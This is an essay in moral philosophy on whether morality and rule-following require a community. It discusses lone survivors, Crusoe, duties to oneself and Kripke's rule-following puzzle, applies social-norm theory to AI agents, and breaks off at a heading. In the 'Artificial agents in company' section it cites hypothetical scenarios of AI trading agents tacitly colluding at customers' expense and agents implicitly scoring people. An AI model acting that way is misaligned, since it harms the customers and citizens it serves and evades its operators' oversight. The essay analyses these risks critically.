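# Whether morality requires a community, and how cooperative norms apply to AI agents

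## Three questions about morality and community

Most of what people call morality concerns how they treat one another, including keeping promises, sharing fairly, and avoiding or repairing harm. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether morality could exist without a community. The question now matters to computer scientists too, because artificial agents act among people who do not count them as members of any community. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one.

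- Could an agent who is entirely alone be under moral requirements?
- Does morality, as a practice that people carry on, exist because it solves problems of cooperation?
- Can an agent follow a community's norms without recognition, that is, without others treating it as someone who can owe things, have things owed to it and answer for its conduct?

Answering yes to any one of these questions leaves the other two open. Suppose everyone on earth has died except one woman, she comes across a dog, and it would be wrong for her to burn it for amusement. Then a solitary agent can be under a moral requirement. We still wouldn't know how human moral codes arose. They may have developed purely as a way for people to live together and still contain a rule that binds her now. We also wouldn't know whether an outsider could follow a community's rules of greeting or inheritance.

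Even if morality exists because of cooperation, that history alone cannot show that anyone is bound by it. In *Human morality*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson describes morality as a system of behaviour that evolved among some social animals and that regulates their interactions. He then imagines an amoralist called Dirk, who accepts this history but sees no more reason to feel bound by morality than to worship the Aztec gods. Jamieson replies that Dirk could not consistently resent people who tortured him, because resentment implies that they did wrong. This reply shows how much Dirk would have to give up, but not that he is bound by morality. The history also does not determine whom morality protects, since on Jamieson's own account sympathy and reasoning later extended moral concern to those who can give nothing back.

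A delivery robot in a bakery queue illustrates the question about recognition. The robot joins the end, waits and moves up, but customers step in front of it without feeling guilty, and nobody would call it rude if it pushed in. If it can still act in light of the rule, so that pushing in would be its mistake and not just a malfunction, then an agent can follow norms without recognition. The case has no bearing on solitary agents, because the bakery is full of people, or on where norms come from, because the queue could have come about for any reason.

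### Agents, patients and two senses of "morality"

A moral agent is a being that can have duties and be responsible for failing in them. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that such a being matters for its own sake, so someone who mistreats it wrongs it. A baby is the standard example of a patient that is not an agent. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, a baby cannot judge right from wrong or act on reasons, but those who can should care about its well-being.

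What "alone" means depends on this distinction. The survivor is the only moral agent left, but philosophers disagree about whether the dog is a moral patient too. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, contrasts the utilitarian view that every sentient being is owed consideration to the extent that it has feelings with a Kantian view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons, who alone are ends in themselves. With no other persons left, the Kantian reason applies only to harm the survivor does to herself. So two people can disagree about the survivor because they disagree about animals, even if they agree about solitude. Haksar also thinks that all agents are patients, unless "agent" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. The robot in the bakery may be an agent only in that weak sense.

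The word "morality" has two senses. In the descriptive sense, it refers to a code of conduct that a group puts forward or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, it refers to a code that would hold under certain conditions, which different theories specify differently; more loosely, it means what one ought to do. A hermit can have a morality in the descriptive sense, since an individual's own code counts as one. Whether the hermit really ought to do anything is a normative question, while the question about cooperation is mostly descriptive.

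The senses of morality differ most where a group's code is terrible. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, discusses communities in which relatives must kill a woman who has "dishonoured" the family. Those who comply gain status, and those who refuse are ridiculed and ostracised. This rule is part of the community's descriptive morality, but it hardly follows that anyone ought to obey it. It is also a problem for the view that morality exists because of cooperation, since the killings do not seem to supply any collective good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) argues more generally that a norm's useful function, where it has one, is usually not why it emerged, though it may help to explain why it lasts. Anyone who holds the cooperation view therefore has to say whether cooperation explains how morality began or why it lasts,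 and has to account for harmful norms.

### Conventions, social norms and moral norms

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who works on the theory of norms, gave an exact definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. It concerns a rule, a population and a type of situation in which interests conflict but everyone could gain. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough people in it meet these conditions:

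- Each knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
- Each prefers to conform, on condition that she believes both that enough others conform (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect her to conform (a *normative expectation*). For some people the normative expectation has to include the possibility of sanctions, which are any costs or rewards that others attach to behaviour, from a frown to exclusion.

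A customer in a busy bakery knows the rule about queues. She has watched people wait their turn for years and expects them to do so today (an empirical expectation). She also believes they think she ought to wait (a normative expectation). She would like her bread sooner, but while she holds both expectations she prefers to wait. If the crowd rushes the counter, she loses the empirical expectation and may rush too. If she learns that nobody in this shop minds being overtaken, she loses the normative expectation and can walk to the front with a clear conscience.

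On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody visibly follows it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing. This secrecy makes sense only if they had a norm of reciprocity, but an observer who merely counted acts of reciprocity would have found few and concluded that they had no such norm.

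A convention, such as driving on the right, is a regularity that each person follows because others do, and that is in each person's own interest to follow when others do. On 3 September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change went smoothly, as Bicchieri recounts in *Diagnosing Norms*, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once everyone expected everyone else to be on the right. Queueing is different because each customer would gain by going straight to the front, and whoever does so makes the others wait longer. Queues therefore need normative expectations, while traffic mostly does not.

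A moral norm is a rule that people believe applies regardless of what others do or expect. Bicchieri's test is whether "others did it too" is a reasonable excuse for breaking the rule. It is reasonable for someone who hasn't paid dues when nobody pays, but not for a soldier who murdered prisoners alongside his comrades. She grants that the line between social and moral norms may not be sharp, and that even people's most valued principles can give way under pressure, citing the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers.

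Under these definitions, no social norm can exist for a lone agent, because she has nobody to form expectations about. Bicchieri opens her 2014 chapter with a lone survivor who still has a motorcycle club's red bandanna in one pocket. No one is left to take offence if it stays there, and the norm no longer exists because the shared beliefs behind it are gone. Moral norms need not lapse in the same way, because a commitment to them never depended on what others were doing.

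Bicchieri counts the rules of justice and fairness as social norms, because people's willingness to keep them depends on others keeping them. She thinks fairness norms are good only for their part in regulating how a society distributes goods and privileges. She counts the prohibition on killing as a moral norm. On her account, then, a large part of what people call morality needs a community, but another part does not. She also holds that people's attitude to a rule makes it social or moral. A man who would kill his sister for honour even if all his neighbours had given up the practice holds a moral norm in this sense. Her classification therefore describes how people hold their rules and doesn't establish which rules are right.

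### The prisoner's dilemma

In a standard model of the conflict of interest behind many social norms, two traders who will never meet again agree to exchange parcels. Each can cooperate by sending the goods or defect by sending an empty box. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well each trader does, with the first trader's payoff listed first.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
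|---|---|---|
| First trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First trader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second trader cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperating, and the first trader doesn't need to guess what the second will do. The second trader can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

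An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here, because either trader could switch to defection and go from 3 to 5. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains by switching, from 0 to 1. Only mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a trader who alone switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. This reasoning changes when the same traders play repeatedly, and the same conflict arises among many people when they share a resource.

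Bicchieri claims that social norms change the game. Suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator loses 3 points, because other traders hear of it and refuse to deal with him. His payoff falls from 5 to 2, so cooperating with a cooperator, which pays 3, is now the better choice. Against a defector, defecting still pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. The new game has two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Some people need no penalty to change their preference, because they find it reasonable that others expect them to cooperate.

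In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object to models that start from preferences and payoffs, because someone must supply the payoffs from outside and small changes in them can reverse the result. They instead model a person on a large language model, which continues a pattern it has learned. Their modelled person acts by answering, roughly, the question of what someone like me does in a situation like this. This fits the way most people join a queue without thinking. Bicchieri can accommodate that too, since she offers her conditions as a reconstruction of norm-following and not as a record of conscious deliberation. However, the theory Leibo and colleagues propose assumes individuals who have already absorbed a culture. They concede that it explains less about where culture came from, which is the most important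 question for anyone asking about morality and cooperation.

### Artificial agents in company

The question about recognition has become practical for AI systems. Much like the people in Leibo and colleagues' theory, an agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of human culture, which it has absorbed from text. It can describe the etiquette of queues, for example. But people who deal with it may feel no duty to keep a promise to it, and gossip, shame and ostracism, which help sustain many human norms, may have no effect on it. If following a norm requires membership in a community, the agent's developers must either secure some kind of standing for it there or control it by other means. If membership isn't required, it might be enough for the agent to know the rules or be good at learning them from people's reactions.

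People can also easily mistake such an agent's behavior for following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A robot that waits at the end of every queue, whatever the people around it do, is not following one, because its waiting does not depend on anyone's expectations. Its owner may want exactly that, but the robot will keep waiting even after everyone else has stopped queuing.

AI agents now also deal with one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines scenarios in which risks arise from the interaction between agents and cannot be deduced from any single agent. In an electricity market, trading agents begin to collude tacitly. In social welfare, a system of agents ends up scoring people implicitly. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the first shows traders cooperating at their customers' expense, a possibility that discussions of cooperation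 tend to obscure. Agents could develop stable norms among themselves that are bad for everyone else.

### What different kinds of evidence can reach

Whether a lone agent is under moral requirements is a question for philosophical argument. Philosophers imagine a last survivor and judge whether any moral requirements still apply to that person. They then have to weigh the possibility that people make these judgements for reasons other than their being true. Experiments on behaviour cannot answer the question because they record only what agents do, nor can theorems about games, which show only what follows from assumed payoffs.

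Theorems about cooperation show which arrangements can last among agents with given interests. Showing that human morality came about in that way requires studies of people, and theories that build morality on the theorems have to fit both the theorems and the studies. A theory that did would explain the codes people hold, but it would still not answer Dirk.

Evidence on recognition is more mixed. Philosophical arguments about rules concern whether an agent outside every community could follow one. Formal models specify exactly what an artificial agent would have to represent or learn. Controlled experiments show whether AI agents cooperate, or pick up a community's norms, when a researcher varies one condition at a time. Reports on AI populations that run without intervention cover richer behaviour, but make it much harder to tell what caused it. Conduct that fits a rule is weak evidence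 that the agent is following the rule. A better test is to change what the agent has reason to expect of others and see whether its conduct changes too. But this test cannot distinguish an agent that holds the rule as a moral norm from one that has merely formed a habit, because neither would change its conduct.

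## Thought experiments about an agent who is alone

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James imagined a universe and added minds to it one at a time, to see when good, bad and obligation would first appear. His first universe contains only physical facts, with no God and not even a spectator. James thought no state of it could be better than another, because "betterness is not a physical relation." Nothing in such a universe wants anything, so nothing in it can be good or bad. G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He compared a beautiful world with a filthy one and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, even if no one would ever see either.

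James then adds a single being that can feel. Whatever this being feels to be good is good, because it is "the sole creator of values in that universe". James calls its situation a moral solitude. The being cannot be mistaken about good and bad, since there is no standard outside it. Its only difficulty is that its ideals may conflict. It then has to live by the ones it would most regret betraying or else be unhappy, but whatever ranking of its ideals it settles on is right.

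Adding a second being creates obligations only when one of the two demands something of the other. If they ignore each other, the universe contains twice as much value, but the same thing may be good for one and bad for the other, and there is no shared point of view from which to decide who is right. As James puts it, "without a claim actually made by some concrete person there can be no obligation". He also holds that every claim creates some obligation, and that only a conflicting claim can justify refusing it. A complete moral life therefore needs no more than "one rock with two loving souls upon it".

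James separates goods from obligations because a thing can be good for one being alone, but an obligation needs a source. He rejects an abstract moral order as that source, which leaves only the demands of actual minds. But he also writes that "any desire is imperative to the extent of its amount", and the solitary being has desires. Its wish to be healthy next year looks like a claim on what it does today. James rules out only "outward" obligation in a moral solitude, so he may have room for inward obligation, if a being can have obligations to itself.

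James's account also gives some weight to every demand, however vile. When relatives demand that a woman die for "dishonouring" the family, James has to say that their demand creates an obligation, which her own demand to live outweighs. Since he measures demands by their amount, the demands of a large enough crowd might outweigh hers. Most people would say the relatives' demand counts for nothing. That judgment requires a standard that a demand can fail to meet, and such a standard might also apply to a solitary being.

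### Robinson Crusoe and the word "moral"

Kurt Baier argued in *The Moral Point of View* (1958) that Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, would have no use for morality. Suppose that A would benefit from killing B, and B from killing A. If each person ought simply to pursue his own interest, each has a duty to kill the other. SIUE's *Baier*, a set of university lecture notes, explains the contradiction this creates, in which A's attempt to kill B is both right, because it is A's duty, and wrong, because it stops B from doing his. Baier concludes that people need moral rules, which stand above individual interests, to settle conflicts between them. Crusoe can be prudent or foolish, but he doesn't need such rules because nobody's interests conflict with his.

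McGinn, in *Ethical Socialism*, reaches a similar conclusion: "At the level of the individual morality does not exist." He argues that friendships, families and towns would collapse without rules against lying, theft and violence, and that people cannot bear to live without company. He extends the argument to animals, which would run away from anyone who treated them with no moral respect. But a goat in a pen cannot run away, and tormenting it seems just as wrong. People may care so much about morality because it holds groups together, but an act could also be wrong for other reasons.

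The philosopher W. D. Falk answered this kind of position, though without naming Baier, in "Morality, Self, and Others", an essay reprinted in Bloomfield's *Morality and Self-Interest* (2008). It opens with a dialogue between two characters, In and Out, in which Out finds it inconceivable that a man could have moral duties on a desert island "devoid of man or beast". The character In replies that people apply two tests when they call a requirement moral. It must exist for the sake of others, and it must bind a person seriously, whatever he would prefer to do. Crusoe's requirements fail the first test but may still pass the second. Similarly, Falk points out, a lay psychoanalyst is not a doctor but may still cure people as a doctor does.

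Suppose Crusoe has salvaged some casks of rum and is drinking himself helpless. He has ample reason to stop, and stopping will take as much effort as keeping a difficult promise. Falk's own example is a woman who cannot bring herself to leave a demanding parent. Someone might soundly advise her that she ought to consider herself, even if leaving is hard on the parent. Falk also thinks that one personal commitment comes before all others, which is to look honestly for the reasons that bear on one's conduct and to act on them without self-deception. Crusoe can keep or betray this commitment even though he is alone, and anyone who lacks it may never face up to what they owe other people.

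The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished what a person *ought* to do, meaning the best or most reasonable thing, from what he has an *obligation* to do, which requires a social rule or someone else's claim. On this view, Crusoe ought to do many things but has no obligations. Falk replies that people hold one another answerable for neglecting others because they already ought to consider others and can know that they ought. Blame gives them an added motive to do so but doesn't create the requirement. If Falk is right, the requirement still holds on an empty island, where no one can blame Crusoe.

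However, Falk's standard for being bound is easy to meet. He thinks a person is bound whenever the reasons would determine his choice if he attended to them properly, and he uses "ought" only when the person is reluctant. A Crusoe who hates the taste of boiled water has decisive reasons to drink it and must overcome his reluctance, yet few people would call this an obligation. Falk therefore shows that a solitary agent can have reasons as weighty as moral ones, but he does not quite show that they bind him as a promise would.

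Part of the dispute is about what the word "morality" means, as Falk himself says. Bloomfield distinguishes a social conception of morality, which starts from how people should treat others, from a Socratic one, which starts from how a person should live. A man alone on an island has no morality by definition on the social conception, but he faces moral questions every day on the Socratic one. We can't determine whether Crusoe can owe himself anything by choosing between these definitions.

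### Duties to oneself

In 1959 Marcus Singer argued that nobody can have a duty to himself. The argument has three premises, which Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes and examines:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and so release A.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.

Suppose that Crusoe, as both A and B, owes it to himself to stay sober. By the first premise he has a right against himself, and by the second he can give up that right and release himself from the duty, but by the third he can't release himself. This is a contradiction, so Crusoe has no such duty. The third premise rests on the idea that an obligation a person can drop whenever he likes isn't an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Singer took ordinary talk of owing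 things to oneself as metaphor. On this reading, saying that someone "owes it to herself" to take a holiday means that she has every right to take one and would be foolish not to.

Even if Singer's argument is sound, it rules out only duties *to* oneself, which differ from duties *about* oneself. If Crusoe promised a dying shipmate that he would stay sober, his duty is to the shipmate, although it concerns his own drinking. He may also have duties that are not to anyone in particular. For example, a utilitarian can say that Crusoe ought to make himself happy because this adds to the happiness in the world. The argument frees him from all moral requirements only if every moral requirement is a duty to someone.

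Immanuel Kant had already stated the contradiction in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but he rejected the conclusion. He wrote that without duties to oneself there would be "no duties whatsoever" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*). Kant thought that other people can bind me only through a law that my own reason lays down, so I must be able to bind myself before anyone else can. He avoided the contradiction by separating the reason that lays down the law from the power of choice that must obey it. Timmermann (2006), in *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended*, agrees that morality makes no sense without such duties. On Kant's view, Crusoe has many of them, including duties not to kill himself, not to stupefy himself with drink and not to let his abilities go to waste.

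But Kant's argument does not show to whom these duties are owed. A borrower's own signature binds her, but she owes the money to the lender. Similarly, all duty might depend on a capacity to bind oneself. Crusoe has that capacity, but he might still owe himself nothing. Many later Kantians answer Singer differently, saying that duties to oneself require a person to value himself for the right reasons, and that nobody can cancel this requirement the way a lender can cancel a debt. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody could ever enforce is closer to advice.

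Paul Schofield accepts that nobody can have a duty to himself that he can waive, but argues that people have some duties to themselves that they cannot waive. For example, a young woman who smokes heavily may give herself lung cancer. Only she, as a patient decades later, could release herself from the duty not to do this, and she cannot now take up that patient's point of view. Schofield treats the young woman and the later patient as the same person. On his view, Crusoe has duties to himself as long as he has a future. Muñoz replies that this would forbid too much. A woman who agrees to have her wisdom teeth out cannot yet take up the point of view of the groggy patient in the chair, so she would wrong herself by going to the dentist. Schofield could let her later relief make up for the discomfort, but then the patient in the chair could no longer veto the extraction.

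Muñoz himself rejects Singer's third premise. Ropes can hold a man even if they would fall off at his first movement, and Crusoe can likewise be under a duty until he releases himself. In the logic of obligation, where ◊ means "it is permissible that", Singer's idea becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

This formula means that anything a person may make permissible is already permissible. Muñoz gives a counterexample in which Carol's neighbour may ask to borrow her bicycle, and if she agrees, he may ride it to work. He may therefore make riding it permissible, but he wrongs her if he takes it without asking.

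A more serious objection is that a duty should give a person some reason to comply, and a duty he can cancel at will seems to give none. Muñoz accepts this, and replies that some duties to other people work the same way. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know she would happily let you off if you rang. Your promise gives you a reason not to leave her stranded, but no reason to drive there when you could ring instead. Muñoz argues that a fact is a reason against doing something only if it would still count against it if you did it. Deciding to harm yourself includes consenting to the harm, so the duty against it ends as soon as you decide.

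On this defence, Crusoe still has duties to himself, but they almost never affect what he should do. If deciding to open another cask cancels his duty to stay sober, the duty never gives him a reason to leave the cask shut. Elsewhere in the paper, Muñoz says that a person can release himself from a duty only if he takes the choice seriously and has fairly good reasons. If Crusoe drinks on impulse, he does not meet that condition, so he has not waived the duty and breaks it by drinking. But then Muñoz's explanation of why he has no reason to stay sober no longer applies. Muñoz also suspects that some duties cannot be waived at all, though he admits that he has no theory of why. Torturing someone for fun wrongs him even if he consents, and perhaps a person can wrong himself in the same way.

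### An animal, a forest and people not yet born

Crusoe may have company that is not another agent. Four moral theories then give different answers:

- **Consequentialism:** the value of an act's results makes it right or wrong.
- **Kant's ethics:** people must treat persons, themselves included, as ends and never merely as means.
- **T. M. Scanlon's contractualism:** an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon set out this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).
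- **Stephen Darwall's account of obligation:** to have a moral obligation is to be accountable for what one does, so that members of the moral community have the authority to demand it. Darwall set out this view in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006).

| | Crusoe ruins himself with drink | Crusoe torments a goat | The last man destroys a forest | A survivor poisons people born after her death |
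|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Wrong, if his own welfare counts | Wrong | Depends on whether things that feel nothing have value | Wrong |
| Kant | Wrongs himself | Wrongs himself | Wrongs himself | Wrongs them |
| Scanlon | Not a wrong to anyone else | Depends on whether someone may object for the goat | Not a wrong to anyone else | Wrongs them |
| Darwall | Wrong, if he can hold himself to account | Wrong, if he can hold himself to account | Wrong, if he can hold himself to account | Wrong, if she can hold herself to account |

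If Crusoe torments a goat on his island, a consequentialist will count the goat's pain, whoever else is there. James would agree, because he lets "any creature, however weak" make a demand. Kant held that people have no duties to animals, but that cruelty to them breaks a duty to oneself because it dulls one's sympathy. If Singer is right that nobody has duties to himself, Kant has no grounds for objecting to Crusoe's cruelty. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, avoids the problem in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) by arguing that animals are ends in themselves. Scanlon considers letting a trustee object to principles on an animal's behalf. He also allows that an act can be wrong in a broader sense even if it breaks no duty that people owe one another.

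In 1973, the environmental philosopher Richard Routley described a "last man", the only survivor of a worldwide collapse, who sets about destroying every living thing he can, killing the animals painlessly. Routley was attacking the view that people may do as they like if they harm nobody else and do not irreparably harm themselves. On that view the last man does nothing wrong, but Routley thought he obviously does.

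Suppose only plants are left, so that animals do not affect the answer. A consequentialist who values only pleasure and the absence of pain has no objection to destroying them, but one who agrees with Moore that beauty has value even when unseen does. Kant thought that wanton destruction of natural beauty, like cruelty to animals, violates a duty to oneself. Scanlon holds that the value of a forest alone does not give a person grounds to reject a principle, so he would have to place the wrong in the part of morality that goes beyond what we owe to each other.

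Readers may also be condemning the man's character, since someone who spends his last days burning forests seems spiteful. One test is to imagine that lightning burns down the same forests after he dies. Readers who think this also makes the world worse are judging the loss of the forests, while those who don't were probably judging the man.

**People not yet born.** Suppose the last person alive knows that an automated clinic will bring frozen embryos to birth a century after her death, and she leaves a leaking store of poison beside it. Scanlon holds that we can wrong people who will exist in the future, so her victims' absence does not excuse her. James's formula has trouble with this case because it requires someone to have made a claim, and nobody has yet. If he counted claims that people will make later, she could have obligations even with no living companion.

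The case becomes harder if she chooses which embryos the clinic will use and picks ones that will have worse lives, though still lives worth living. None of the resulting people can complain that she made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A consequentialist can still object that the result is worse than if she had chosen the others. Scanlon has more difficulty explaining why she acted wrongly, because his theory depends on whether individuals could object to what she did.

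On Darwall's view, all four cases depend on whether accountability needs an actual accuser. He thinks every member of the moral community shares its authority to make demands, and that a person who feels guilt is making those demands on herself. The survivor who finds a dog can therefore demand of herself, on the community's behalf, that she not burn it. She belongs to that community because she can make such demands and answer them, even though no one else is alive. On this reading, an obligation requires an agent who is capable of accountability, but it doesn't require anyone else to be present.

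A stricter reading would require someone else who could call her to account. Her obligation would then end when the last other person died, but the dog's pain would still be a reason not to burn it. Falk would ask why anyone has the authority to demand that she spare the dog, if not because she already ought to. Darwall can answer that the pain gives her a reason and that accountability turns this reason into an obligation. They would then agree that she should spare the dog, but disagree about whether to call this an obligation and whether blame would be appropriate if she burned it.

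### What judgements about these cases can show

Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for a person alone on an island to torment a goat cannot also believe that every wrong requires a second agent. Such a thought experiment can refute a general claim only for people who accept the judgement about the case, and it cannot show that the judgement is true. People learn to disapprove of cruelty to animals from others around them, and they may react the same way to the island case even though disapproval no longer serves any purpose there.

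The same suspicion applies to the judgement that Crusoe's drinking is merely foolish. Falk observes that people are lenient about self-neglect because it does not threaten them. If social training explains why people condemn cruelty on the island, it may equally explain why they excuse drunkenness there. Such an explanation weakens the support a judgement gives to a theory, but does not show that the judgement is false.

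The solitude in these thought experiments is also incomplete. The reader brings her own preferences to the scene, which is why James told his audience to set the philosopher's private interests aside even when imagining a lifeless universe. Crusoe grew up among other people, who gave him his language and his conscience, so his case bears on what remains of morality after a person loses company. It does not settle whether a being that had never had company could be an agent or follow a rule.

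Some parts of morality clearly need a second agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you cannot steal your own lunch money, deceive yourself with a lying promise or hit yourself against your own will. Crusoe has nobody to bargain fairly with and nobody who could forgive him. Other requirements need only a moral patient, who does not have to be able to hold anyone to account. Cruelty needs a victim that can suffer, and poisoning future people needs victims who will one day exist. The case for these requirements is fairly strong, because a consequentialist and a Kantian such as Korsgaard accept them for different reasons.

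The requirements that may hold without another agent or moral patient are self-respect, honesty with oneself and sparing the forest. Each depends on a claim that philosophers still dispute. Self-respect depends on the claim that a duty to oneself can survive one's own consent, honesty with oneself on the claim that strong enough reasons amount to an obligation, and sparing the forest on the claim that a thing can have value even if nobody will ever experience it. Honesty with oneself has the strongest case of the three. Muñoz suggests that a person can release himself from a duty only by taking the choice seriously. If so, Crusoe could not give up Falk's commitment to weighing his reasons honestly without first weighing them honestly.

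## Arguments that following a rule takes a community

When Crusoe resolves not to drink the rum, he sets himself a rule. The thought experiments about him rely on the assumption that he can follow or break such a rule alone. Some philosophers think he can do so only because he once lived among people, and a few think he cannot do so at all. If either group is right, a being that had always been alone could not keep or break a resolution, let alone a moral duty.

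These arguments depend on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving as it requires. Martin Kusch, in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of his book *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002), illustrates it with the escalators of the London Underground, where the rule, posted on signs, is to stand on the right. Many tourists who can't read the signs stand on the right anyway, but they aren't following the rule, because they don't know there is one. Kusch adds that someone who follows a rule must be able to think she is keeping it when she isn't. The dispute is about whether a person can make this mistake if nobody else could ever correct her.

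### The puzzle about "plus"

The best-known argument that following a rule takes a community comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it, so they often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

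- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, and if Jones wants to go on using the word as before, she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that no such fact exists. He could later make the same argument about what she means now.

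The puzzle applies to any rule. A customer who has waited in hundreds of queues may never have met one with more than 57 people. Perhaps her rule has been to wait her turn in queues of up to 57 people and walk to the front of longer ones. An answer to the sceptic must pick out the ordinary rule from all such rivals. Kripke also requires the answer to show why Jones *should* say 125, not just that she will.

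### Answers to the sceptic

Jones may reply that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can question what she meant by "count", as he did with "plus". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for a heap made from two others if either of them had 57 marbles or more. Any further rule she cites to explain "count" will contain words open to the same doubt.

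A mental image does not settle which rule Jones is following either. She may picture two rows of dots sliding together whenever she adds, but someone who meant quus could have the same picture and apply it differently to large numbers. Even if a special feeling came with every sum, she could not tell from it which answer was right.

Many philosophers have looked instead to dispositions. Jones is disposed to answer new questions with the sum, and perhaps her meaning plus consists in having that disposition. Kripke raised three problems for this proposal. First, some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, most people would say that she adds badly, but if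 her dispositions fix what she means, she is calculating some other function perfectly. Third, a disposition concerns what Jones would say and leaves out what she ought to say.

Simon Blackburn answered the problem about long numbers by comparing Jones to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

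Kripke argued that his objections also apply to a machine built to add. Its parts may jam or melt, and whether this counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer wanted it to do. If he is right, the bakery robot's mechanism alone can't make it a mistake for the robot to push in.

Two other answers do not depend on dispositions. David Lewis held that Jones means plus because adding is a more natural way of going on than "quadding", which does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Critics object that Jones knows what she means without comparing how natural the candidates are. Other philosophers say that meaning plus is a basic fact about Jones, which nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke called this desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had just assumed that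 facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. If Lewis or McGinn is right, answering the sceptic does not require a community. The argument for the community therefore starts from a premise that many philosophers reject.

### The sceptical solution

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Jones, taken by herself, makes it true that she means addition by "plus". He asks instead when other people are entitled to say that she does, and why it is useful to say so. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and when her errors are not bizarre. Someone who forgets to carry can pass this test, but someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57 cannot. Such judgements are useful because people need to know whom they can deal with, as when a shopper who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

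On this account, people can call Jones's answer correct or incorrect because they can compare it with their own. If they consider her by herself, they have nothing to compare her answer with, and whatever seems right to her is right.

Kripke allows that we can call Crusoe a rule-follower, but says that in doing so we are "taking him into our community" and applying the tests that its members apply to one another. Crusoe can be physically isolated, since Kripke rules out only a rule-follower *considered* in isolation. On this account, an artificial agent that passed the tests could also be called a rule-follower. Kusch finds Kripke's view of Crusoe incoherent, because people test one another by talking and asking for explanations, and nobody can talk to Crusoe.

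Boghossian and others raise a deeper objection to Kripke's Wittgenstein, who replaces facts about meaning with the conditions under which people may say "Jones means plus". Those conditions are themselves a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes it true that people follow this rule and not a deviant one. If no fact does, his solution fails for the same reason as the answers it replaced.

Philosophers who connect rules with communities disagree about how close the connection must be. The table applies four versions of the view, drawn from Kusch's classification, to two kinds of solitary person and to a language model.

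| What following a rule requires | A castaway who grew up among people | A person isolated from birth | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part now in a group that follows the same rule (Kusch) | No, if he is now socially isolated | No | Only if it counts as taking part |
| Having once taken part in a group that followed rules (the most common version) | Yes | No | Only if its training counts as taking part |
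| Behaving in ways that an existing group judges similar to its own (Kripke) | Yes, if he passes the group's tests | Yes, if she passes the group's tests | Yes, if it passes the group's tests |
| Behaving as members of some imaginable community would (Christopher Peacocke) | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

### Whether a lone person can check herself

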